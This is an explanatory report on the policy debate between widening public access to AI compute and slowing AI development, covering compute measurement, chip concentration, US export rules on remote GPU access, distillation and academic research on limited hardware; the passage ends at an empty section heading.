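# Widening access to AI computing power or slowing AI adoption: the policy debate

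## What shared AI infrastructure is and what could be slowed

Shared AI infrastructure consists of computers, datasets and trained models that people can use without owning them, usually because a government pays part of the cost. Building current AI takes a great deal of computing power, and a handful of companies hold most of the machines that can do it. Governments in India, Europe, the United States and elsewhere therefore run programmes that provide computing time to universities, start-ups and public bodies. Other people, including the heads of some of those companies, want AI to move more slowly. These two demands sometimes conflict, but "AI" covers several activities, and a policy that widens access to one may not affect a policy that slows another.

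### The machines and the units

*Compute* is the industry's term for computing power. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, describes it as a stack, with chips at the bottom, then the software that lets programmers use them, then the servers, cabling and cooling that keep them running. A university that buys a thousand chips but has no hall with enough electricity to run them does not have usable compute.

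The most important chips are graphics processing units, or *GPUs*. Engineers designed them to draw video games, which requires doing the same simple calculation on many pixels at once, and AI models need similar arithmetic. Google's tensor processing units do the same job for AI, and people in the field often call all such chips "GPUs". One chip running for one hour is a GPU-hour, and most programmes allocate computing time in this unit.

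A *FLOP*, short for floating-point operation, is one piece of arithmetic on decimal numbers, such as multiplying 3.2 by 1.5. The size of a model's training is measured by the total number of FLOP used. *EngGPT2* (2026), a technical report on a European language model, says the main stage of training took about 235,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's A100 chips. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second, and the developers achieved 65.5 trillion, or 21% of the peak. Multiplying 65.5 trillion by 3,600 seconds and by 235,000 hours gives about 5.5 × 10²² FLOP. Later stages brought the total to 5.7 × 10²² FLOP and some 250,000 GPU-hours, which cost €500,000 at €2 an hour. According to the summary in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the largest training runs in the world probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, which is roughly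 1,750 times the EngGPT2 total.

*Training* means building a model from data. A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to predict the next piece of a text. Training starts with more or less random weights and adjusts them after each batch of predictions. Apertus, a Swiss public model with 70 billion weights, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) puts the training at about 6 million GPU-hours on 4,096 GPUs, which works out to about two months of continuous running.

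*Fine-tuning* means adjusting a finished model's weights by training it on more data. A tax office might train a general model on ten thousand past enquiries and the correct replies. Developers do something similar with far more text to teach a model a whole language, and usually call it continued pre-training.

*Inference* means running a finished model to get an answer, as ChatGPT does each time someone asks it a question. A single answer costs very little, but the total cost grows with the number of users, and models that work through intermediate steps before replying use more compute for each answer.

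An *open-weight* model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so that anyone with suitable chips can download, run and alter them. Meta's Llama models are an example. The company behind ChatGPT keeps the weights, and users send it their questions. Lu and colleagues point out that most models called "open source" are only open-weight, because their developers withhold some of the data or training details.

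### What "democratised access" means

Governments that want to share these things often speak of democratising access. *Democratising Access to AI Infrastructure* (Jain, 2025), a white paper from the office of India's Principal Scientific Adviser, defines the phrase as making compute, datasets and models "available and affordable" to a wide range of users. Its example for compute is India's national pool of GPUs, which the government rents out at a subsidised rate. For datasets, it cites collections of text and speech in Indian languages, and for models, it cites InLegalBERT, which researchers trained on Indian legal texts.

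The paper belongs to a series of explanatory briefs, and the office warns readers not to take the views in them as its formal policy. The definition is still useful because it sets two conditions, availability and affordability, and infrastructure can meet one without the other. Chips that anyone may rent at the market price are available but too expensive for a doctoral student, while a free public machine with a year's queue is affordable but, for most purposes, unavailable. The definition does not require ownership, as Jain wants small organisations to be able to use the infrastructure without owning it.

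The definition also does not require that users have a say in running the machines. Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, an essay on AI far beyond human ability, complains that "democratise" has too many meanings, and distinguishes spreading AI among the people from putting a democratic government in charge of it. Existing programmes do neither very fully. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of collective ownership schemes, describes the American and European programmes as real public provision, but still some distance from self-government by users. Davies and Vipra define *public compute* loosely as any initiative that uses government funds to give particular groups access to compute, whether through hardware, vouchers for a commercial cloud service or time on a public supercomputer.

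### Using a model, adapting one, training one

"Access" also needs to be divided into types, because the most expensive form costs millions of times as much as the cheapest. Lu and colleagues describe the ways a government can obtain a language model, and these can be simplified to three.

*Using* a model means sending it questions through a chat window or an API, which lets one program call another and is billed by the token. The user needs almost no hardware and can start the same day, but the user's data goes to the supplier, who can raise the price, alter the model or suspend the service.

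*Adapting* a model means training an existing model further, generally an open-weight one. Whoever does this starts with general abilities that someone else paid to develop, and keeps control of the adapted model. According to figures collected by Lu and colleagues, AI Singapore, a state-backed programme, used about 76,000 GPU-hours to adapt a 70-billion-weight Llama model to the languages of Southeast Asia. Meta had used about 6.4 million GPU-hours to train Llama 3 70B, a model of the same family and size, so the adaptation took a little over 1% as many GPU-hours as the original training.

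*Training from scratch* gives the builder control over everything, including the training data, but the builder must also pay for everything, including the chips. Experienced engineers are scarce, and large training runs often break down. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its biggest Llama 3 model, more than half of them caused by faults in the GPUs or their memory.

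Published figures for the computing used to adapt and train models tend to be too low, because they often cover only the final successful run. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on the Swiss model's successor, is unusual in also giving the project's total. The team made the new version by training the old one further. The main runs used about 2 million GPU-hours and 1.1 gigawatt-hours of electricity, compared with roughly 5 gigawatt-hours for the original, but the project received 9 million GPU-hours over its whole life. A public grant that covered only the main runs would have provided less than a quarter of that total.

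The line between adapting a model and training one is also blurry. *Thomson* (2026) describes a model that its developers made by further training an existing one. This took 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times what EngGPT2 needed to train from scratch. (It took only 88,000 GPU-hours, but on a much newer chip, and hours on different chips are not comparable.) Thomson's total is still about a twentieth of the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the European Union's AI Act begins to apply its stricter duties. Much serious work therefore falls below a limit set at the frontier, the level of the most capable current models.

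### Four things to slow

The most concrete proposals in the United States concern building data centres. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) explains a moratorium as a temporary legal pause on their construction, approval or expansion. Hawley, a Republican senator, wants one, as does Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative who has a bill to impose it. Leading House Democrats called for one on 17 November, according to News From The States' *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). New York State already has a moratorium, and a further bill with stringent rules was on its way to the governor in early December, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough* (2026). Newsweek lists complaints about electricity bills, land, pollution, noise and secretive deals with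 local officials, but none about dangerous models.

People who worry about dangerous models want to slow *the training of frontier models*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asks developers to improve their models' abilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Such a policy can leave users with more compute than before. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose auditing how AI companies divide their compute and then shifting some of it from research on new capabilities to serving customers. In their illustration, the share of a company's compute used for this research falls from 64% to 19%, while the share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%.

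*Releasing models* comes later, and a developer can slow it by holding back a finished model or giving it to a few organisations first. Frazier (2026), a legal scholar, recounts in *The End of the AI Binary* that Anthropic and OpenAI both did this in spring 2026 with models that the UK's AI Security Institute had found could let an unskilled attacker carry out extensive cyberattacks. Frazier wants Congress to require vetting before release.

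*AI adoption in the economy* is the spread of AI through firms, schools, hospitals and public offices. A health ministry would slow adoption if it required clinical trials before any hospital could use a diagnostic model, but AI laboratories could continue training models as before.

Each of these brakes presses on a different kind of access.

| What slows down | Using a model | Adapting a model | Training from scratch |
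|---|---|---|---|
| Building data centres | Affected over time, as demand outgrows capacity | Affected over time | Affected most, public machines included unless exempt |
| Training frontier models | Existing models unaffected; better ones come later | Existing open models unaffected; better ones come later | Affected only near the frontier |
| Releasing models | Affected for the models held back | Affected if the weights stay private | Largely unaffected |
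| Adopting AI in the economy | Affected in the sectors that the rules cover | Work can go on, but use of the result may wait | Largely unaffected |

The general halt on construction in the top row is a problem for anyone who wants public compute, because it would stop university supercomputers as well as company ones. Both need a building and a grid connection. A limit on frontier training would leave nearly all university work unaffected.

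### Who holds the two positions

People who want wider access point to what *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* calls the compute divide: a few organisations can train frontier models, while universities, smaller firms and most of the world work with orders of magnitude less compute. They object both to the price of compute and to the power it gives those who control it, who decide what gets built and how it can be tested. Governments that dislike depending on foreign suppliers tend to hold this view, as do academics, start-ups and development organisations. The letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* defends downloadable models in particular. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) calls for public compute that explicitly serves developing countries, for running models as well as building them. O'Malley (2026), in *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue*, applies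 the argument to individuals who run out of tokens before finishing their work. Davies and Vipra sympathise with the aim but warn that public money for compute can end up strengthening the dominant technology companies.

People who want a slower pace argue that AI's abilities are growing faster than anyone's capacity to control them. Amodei names loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption as risks, and adds that commercial competition makes them worse. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the danger depends on how carefully developers train and test their models and on whether they will hold one back, so extra time would be valuable. Safety researchers and employees of AI companies are prominent in this camp, and more than 1,100 such employees signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. *On restraining AI development for the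 sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026), which Carlsmith wrote in a personal capacity while working at Anthropic, calls their goal "capability restraint", meaning the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. Few of them deny AI's benefits, and Amodei expects it to cure most major diseases within ten years. Some critics are suspicious of their motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that the commercial race is harmful, but notes that Anthropic is winning it and asks why the industry should set its own pace.

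A person can, without contradiction, support public compute for universities, whose projects mostly run at a small fraction of frontier scale, and also want frontier companies to slow down. Frazier wants AI to spread widely and quickly, but with the most dangerous models vetted first. Dickens would rather pause frontier development altogether, and discusses spreading AI among the public as a plan in case no pause happens.

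The two policies are hardest to combine when it comes to hardware. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might lose the power to restrain AI, points to the fast-growing number of AI chips in smaller countries and to methods that could spread a large training run across many small, untracked sites. It concedes that nobody knows how much spread would be too much. Anyone who wants both policies therefore has to say how many chips public programmes should supply to new recipients and whether anyone will keep count of them.

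## How computing power determines who builds the most advanced models

Developers of frontier models have to buy computing power, run it for months, and earn enough from the resulting model to pay for the next round. Computing power is the part of this process that governments can most easily supply, withhold or count. Proposals for public compute and proposals to slow AI both rest on the assumption that computing power largely determines who can build which models. That assumption is mostly correct for the most advanced models, but developers with far fewer chips have found several ways to keep up below that level.

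### What a frontier run takes

Engineers estimate the compute in a training run with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model takes about 6ND FLOP, where N is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. To make a prediction, the program multiplies each weight by a number and adds the product to a running total, which takes two operations per weight for every token. Calculating how each weight should change takes about four more. Apertus, the Swiss public model with 70 billion weights, was trained on 15 trillion tokens and therefore took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

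In many large recent models, only a fraction of the weights are used for each token, and N in the formula should count only those. A "trillion-parameter" model may therefore have taken much less computing power to train than its name suggests. The formula also leaves out most of the computing power used in the later stage when a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, because the model has to generate many attempts. Like most published figures, it covers only the final training run.

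As of July 2026, the largest training run of known size was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That figure comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI resources. Developers seldom publish such numbers now, so larger runs may well exist. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the developer achieves 40% of that, about twice the share the EngGPT2 team managed on its older chips, each chip delivers 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour. The whole run would then need about 350 million chip-hours, or ten weeks on 200,000 chips. At $2 a chip-hour, a low price, it would cost $700 million. Renting newer chips in late 2026 would cost more. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) gives a price of $7.19 an hour for Nvidia's B300, which does somewhat more than twice the work of an H100, so the run would cost about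 $1 billion.

A developer with fewer chips cannot make up for the shortage by training for longer. With 1,000 H100s, the same run would take about 40 years. Epoch AI argues that it makes little economic sense for a run to last more than about nine months, and finishing this one in that time would take at least 53,000 H100s in continuous use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the capital cost of a Chinese data centre with the computing power of 81,000 H100s at $6.4 billion. Developers can rent computing power instead of buying it, but only if someone has already built a large enough data centre.

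### A rising price of entry

The computing power needed to build the most advanced models also keeps rising. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year, while chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. Together, these increases in spending and performance per dollar would raise compute a little over fivefold a year (3.5 × 1.49), which implies that bigger budgets have contributed more to the growth than better chips.

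Anyone with a fixed budget falls behind quickly. If a developer could afford a frontier training run one year and spent the same sum two years later, it would get about 2.2 times as much compute. Frontier runs would have grown 25-fold in that time, so the developer's run would be less than a tenth the size of the leader's. A government that pays once for a national supercomputer would fall behind for the same reason.

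The leading companies have sharply increased their spending on computing power. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on it between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100 chips by Epoch AI's November 2026 estimate, and Meta expects to have a data centre equivalent to 3.7 million by January 2028.

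The supply of chips has grown more slowly than the largest training runs. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Developers have made up part of the difference by training for about 1.4 times as long each year, but on current trends they will reach the nine-month limit around 2027. After that, runs can keep growing at the same rate only if the leading developers get a larger share of the world's chips or link more sites together.

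### Who has the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total compute that five frontier developers were each using in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers. The estimates are in H100 equivalents.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
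| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The intervals are wide, especially for Google and Meta, whose AI laboratories share chips with the rest of the company. Growth is easier to establish for OpenAI, which has disclosed that its electrical capacity rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Allowing for better chips, its computing power grew 17-fold in those two years.

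OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from cloud companies, and ownership is more concentrated than use. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. The count tracks purchases of the main makes of chip and misses some owners. Google held the most, largely in chips it designed itself.

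Much of this capacity does not go into frontier models. OpenAI used some 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI thinks the leading developers together probably used less than half. So the world had enough hardware for more frontier developers than existed. A newcomer needed the money to reserve tens of thousands of chips in one place, and an owner willing to provide them.

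Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling. The 10% figure is based on where chips are located and the 5% figure on who owns them, and neither includes compute that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute in the country, though the range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

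The countries and companies with the most computing power build the most advanced models. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* adds up the training compute of frontier models in Epoch AI's database up to August 2026 and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that companies built nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024, a broader category than frontier models, and that Epoch AI identified none from academia.

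### Scale or secret sauce

Counting chips would settle who builds the best models if every developer made equally good use of a chip. Some plainly do better than others, and three researchers at MIT tried to measure by how much. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each they took the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and the training compute given by the formula above. They then fitted an equation of this form:

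log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the score to one minus the score. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%. The period term measures the effect of methods that the whole field had learned by a given date, and the developer term, or "secret sauce", measures the effect of whatever one company does better across all its models. The remainder is specific to the individual model. Since all the terms are on the same scale, any of them can be converted to compute. For example, a method that adds 0.79 has the same effect as using ten times as much compute.

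Shared progress in methods raised compute efficiency by a factor of 7.5 between the first period, which ended in autumn 2023, and the last, which began in mid-2024. Advantages specific to each developer varied more. Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency made 41 times better use of compute than one at the 10th.

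At the frontier, however, compute accounted for most of a model's performance. Its share was 77% for the best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and 88% for the best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Results were similar on a test of hard mathematics, where compute's share of the best score fell from 75% to 73%.

Methods matter much more below the frontier. Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores. By January 2023, a model had first reached a modest score of 15%, after correcting for lucky guesses. The compute a major developer needed to match that score fell fiftyfold, from about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP to 2.5 × 10²¹. The compute used to train EngGPT2 would have been enough for more than twenty models at the lower figure. A developer willing to trail the frontier can therefore match earlier scores with very little hardware.

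The frontier result probably overstates how much scale matters. Llama 2 70B led the sample in its first period, but OpenAI had already released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Starting from a weaker and smaller model makes the later gains in performance and compute look larger. The compute of the sample's top models grew nearly 5,000-fold, while Epoch AI's measured trend implies about 25-fold growth in two years. The data also stop in March 2025, before companies had put much compute into training by practice, which the formula hardly captures.

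Another weakness leads the regression to understate the role of compute. It treats method as separate from compute, but developers find better methods by running experiments on chips, so some of the gains attributed to method depend on compute that wasn't counted. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to such experiments rather than to final training runs.

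### How developers with fewer chips stay close

DeepSeek's models have come close to American ones even though American export controls cut it off from the best chips, so it is the company people usually cite as evidence against the importance of compute. In the MIT figures, however, its advantage over small developers in compute efficiency was modest and well short of Microsoft's. More chips would evidently help it. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, an American think tank's brief on the possible sale of a restricted Nvidia chip, calculates that 280,000 of these chips would give DeepSeek as much computing power as Colossus 2 had in March.

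Gaps between developers are small partly because the computing power used at the frontier grows so fast. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, a developer who can afford only a tenth of the leader's run, and whose budget grows at the same rate, reaches the leader's present scale in about 17 months without any improvement in its methods. The actual lag is shorter. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open-weight model at cybersecurity tasks and matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. At fivefold annual growth, a developer that far behind would have a third to a half of the leader's compute. Chinese companies own a far smaller share of the world's chips than that suggests, so something besides their own chips must be helping them keep up.

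Some of it comes from efficient design. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.4, released on 23 November 2026, has 750 billion parameters, and the company says it matches models with two to three trillion. By the formula, a third of the parameters means a third of the compute if the training data and the share of weights in use stay the same. These savings spread because competitors read the papers and examine the weights, which is why the MIT study found shared progress as well as private.

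Chinese companies get more computing power by renting chips. American rules long barred the sale of the best chips to China but did not stop Chinese companies from renting them in other countries. According to *Remote Access Security Act*, an article by the data-centre contractor Introl, INF Tech rented 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and Tencent signed contracts worth $1.2 billion for 15,000 of them through a Japanese provider. Moonshot, the Beijing start-up that makes the Kimi models, rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas suppliers, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models*. A count of the chips in China would therefore miss most of the computing power used to train Kimi.

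*Distillation* lets a developer benefit from the compute someone else used to train a stronger "teacher" model. The developer sends the teacher a large number of questions, keeps the answers (with the working, if the model shows it) and trains its own model to produce the same text. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would take about 8.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is 1/7,500 of what Apertus needed, or some 600 hours on a single H100. Real efforts are larger, and the answers cost money, but the new model still avoids most of the expensive trial and error by which the teacher learned. Mertens and colleagues count "teacher models" as part of a company's secret sauce, and their formula leaves out the compute used to train the teacher.

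Distillation requires a stronger model to copy, so a developer that relies on it will slow down if the leaders do. It also works only if the stronger model's owner doesn't stop it, and OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at detecting and blocking it. One of The Business Times' sources blames their safeguards for part of the delay to Z.ai's flagship model, GLM-5.5, which the company had planned to release in November 2026.

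Mistral's Large 4 fits the pattern less neatly. The French company released the trillion-parameter model's weights in October 2026, as The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. The release is evidence that a European company can build very large models outside the American and Chinese giants. It doesn't establish that Mistral trained the model at frontier scale, because that also depends on how many tokens the model was trained on and how many of its weights are active at once, which can't be inferred from the parameter count alone.

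Unlike DeepSeek, Amazon is among the world's five largest owners of AI compute. On 1 December it released Ergo, an open-weight model. Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%, but Ergo cost a tenth as much, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Moonshot rents data centres from other companies, yet its Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests. The comparison is not quite fair, because Amazon was aiming for a cheap model rather than the best possible one.

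### The rule of November 2026

A new US rule is now a test of how much the rented chips matter. On 15 November the Commerce Department's export-control office (BIS, 2026) announced the rule, which is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the restrictions on chip sales. It took effect four days later.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes an American rule that requires exporters to get a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the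 threshold equals about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, and the requirement also covers chips already abroad if their owner later uses them to serve such customers. Data centres already serving Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there.

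With 760 H100s, at the rate assumed earlier, a developer could do about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in nine months. That is enough to train Apertus, but only about a seventieth of what Grok 4 needed. The limit therefore allows serious research and the adaptation of existing models, but restricts work on anything near the frontier.

Early reports suggest that losing rented compute would delay Chinese developers, which is consistent with the analysis above. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but people familiar with the company told The Business Times that it expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Faisal reports that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K4, may be delayed until the middle of 2027. Z.ai had hoped to finish GLM-5.5 by the end of the year but may now need until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions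 are under threat as models may fall behind*, says China could lag by up to nine months.

These are worst-case forecasts from unnamed sources, made a week after the rule took effect. Chinese companies may obtain some licences or rent computing power below the threshold. GLM-5.5 was also running late before the rule could have had much effect. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes tighter limits on chips and on distillation as arriving together, so when a Chinese model comes out late, it will be hard to tell which caused the delay.

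Much depends on whether Chinese chips can replace the rented ones. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to move training back home and keep serving customers from abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The food-delivery company Meituan says it has trained a one-trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible. But Chinese chips are scarce. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. The software that runs on Chinese chips is another obstacle. Epoch AI calls it bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will keep preferring Western hardware for at least the next few years, though they can train on Chinese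 chips at a higher cost.

The rule may have made compute cheaper for everybody else. SemiAnalysis tracks $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared, and Asian data centres have begun to look for American tenants. The price of renting a B300 fell by 7% between the end of October and late November, though one month's movement could have other causes. A university or start-up elsewhere may end up renting the capacity that Chinese laboratories cannot use.

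### Money, customers and people

Compute is so expensive that access to it often depends on access to capital. OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier without owning much hardware because investors, and later customers, provided the money to rent it. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026), a review of research on the subject, describes a loop in which compute makes better models, better models attract customers, and their payments finance the next round of infrastructure. A company that also owns an office suite, a search engine or a phone operating system can put its model in front of users immediately and learn from how they use it.

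The six leading Chinese developers earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, by Epoch AI's estimate of October 2026. Lifting every export control would let them buy the best chips, but they would not have the income to buy as many as their American competitors. Most of the people whom public compute programmes are meant to help also lack the income to buy enough computing power. A grant of chip-hours can get a start-up through its first training run, but the start-up needs paying customers to fund later ones.

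Data and staff are harder to measure. The effort that companies put into distillation, and into preventing it, suggests that good training text is very valuable. The 41-fold spread within single companies suggests that individual teams' choices also matter, although the models' different purposes could explain some of that spread.

SpaceXAI has plenty of hardware, including the largest known data centre in the world. But it has begun renting some of its capacity to other companies, such as Anthropic and Google, which had more use for it.

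## What limited computing power does to research outside the large companies

Most academics who study AI have only a few GPUs, yet they write most of the published research on large models. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured both in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*. They collected 34,828 papers that eight leading conferences had accepted between 2022 and 2024, and identified 5,889 about *foundation models*, which are large models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. The share of papers about these models rose from 2% in 2022 to 35% in 2024. The researchers used a language model to extract each paper's hardware and affiliation details, and 229 first authors answered a survey about 312 papers.

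### Most of the papers, few of the chips

The median paper used four GPUs, but a few very large projects raised the mean to 46. Senior authors were academics on 4,851 papers and company researchers on 1,425. These two counts come from a slightly larger pool that includes about 600 papers rejected by or withdrawn from the ICLR conference. Google and Microsoft each published more papers than any university, but 611 academic institutions contributed, compared with only 163 companies.

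The figure of four GPUs is based on limited data, since only 16.5% of the papers state how many GPUs the researchers used. In the survey, authors supplied a GPU count for 288 of the 312 papers, but human readers could find one in only 172 of them. Where both the paper and its author gave a number, 46% of authors reported using more GPUs than the paper indicated and 15% reported fewer. Some of the extra GPUs were used for experiments left out of the final version. The typical project therefore probably used somewhat more than four GPUs, and the count doesn't show how long they ran.

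A larger collection of papers points to a similar amount of hardware. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined 13,921 papers from three conferences on language processing. Among papers that gave enough detail, the median machine's peak speed rose 14-fold, from 91 trillion operations a second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, which equals the peak speed of four A100s. At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI reports, the computation used in the largest training runs grew about 3,000-fold over the same five years. The comparison is rough because the 14-fold figure is for speed and the 3,000-fold figure is for total work.

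Academics can write about three-quarters of the papers while training almost none of the frontier models because most papers don't require a new model. Of the papers in Hao and colleagues' data, 49% studied inference, 36% studied fine-tuning or similar adjustments, and only 13% dealt with *pre-training*, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text. The pre-training papers used significantly more GPUs. Researchers most often used Meta's Llama models, which Meta had already paid to pre-train. Much academic work now depends on companies continuing to publish model weights.

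The counting method also makes universities look more independent than they are. It assigns each paper to the senior author's institution, so a professor's paper counts as academic even if a co-author at Google supplied the chips. Companies also don't have to publish what they learn from training frontier models, and a count of conference papers misses whatever they keep private.

### What fits on four GPUs

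Four GPUs are enough for a good deal of research on models that have already been trained. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per weight, which fits comfortably in the 320 gigabytes of four 80-gigabyte A100s. A researcher can then test it for bias, trace the calculations behind an answer, or fine-tune it by training a small set of added weights. But the best open-weight models are too large for this equipment. GLM-5.4, with 750 billion weights, would need about 375 gigabytes even after compression to half a byte per weight.

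Pre-training is much harder. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, worked out how long academics would need to reproduce several published models. They timed a few training steps on each set of chips, tried up to 22 combinations of memory-saving techniques, and multiplied the fastest result by the number of steps in the original training. These are their estimates, in days, for Pythia, a family of small open language models, on four GPUs of each type:

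| Model size (weights) | RTX 3090 (desktop) | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 35 | 12 | 6 |
| 1 billion | 77 | 18 | 8 |
| 2.8 billion | 485 | 71 | 31 |
| 6.9 billion | 1,769 | 170 | 69 |

One model with a billion weights originally took 64 GPUs three days to train, or 192 GPU-days. Four A100 GPUs can train it in 18 days (72 GPU-days) with well-chosen settings, or in 41 days with the default ones. So some academics are wrong to assume that they can't pre-train a model, at least a small one. Grok 4 is still far out of reach, since four A100s running at 40% of their peak speed would need more than 30,000 years to match its training run.

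Even the feasible runs are often too slow for a proper experiment. To find out whether a new training method works, a researcher has to train at least two models that differ only in that method. For the 2.8-billion-weight Pythia, two runs on four A100s would take 142 days, longer than the median project in the survey by Hao and colleagues, which lasted 123 days. Khandelwal and colleagues cite CLIP, an influential model that links images to text, as an example of what happens when nobody runs the comparison. Researchers first credited CLIP's success to its training objective. Three years passed before controlled experiments showed that they had given the objective too much credit, and in the meantime others had built on the original explanation.

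Small experiments can replace large ones only if their results hold at a larger scale, and sometimes they don't. COLM, a conference on language models, asks its reviewers to accept this risk. Its guidelines, which Hao and colleagues reproduce, acknowledge that some small-scale results will fail later, but warn that restricting such research to rich laboratories would stifle innovation.

Marciniak worries that groups without large-scale compute may be unable to reproduce or challenge what companies say about frontier systems. This argument rests on a literature review rather than a measurement, and how well it holds depends on the claim being checked. If a company says that its model scores 90% on a public test, a university can check by sending the questions through the API, which takes money but no GPUs. If the company says that a new training method raised the score, checking would require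 training the model again without that method, which takes frontier-scale compute and the company's data and code. Checking claims about a closed model's inner workings requires its weights, which a grant of computing time would not provide.

### How the divide opened

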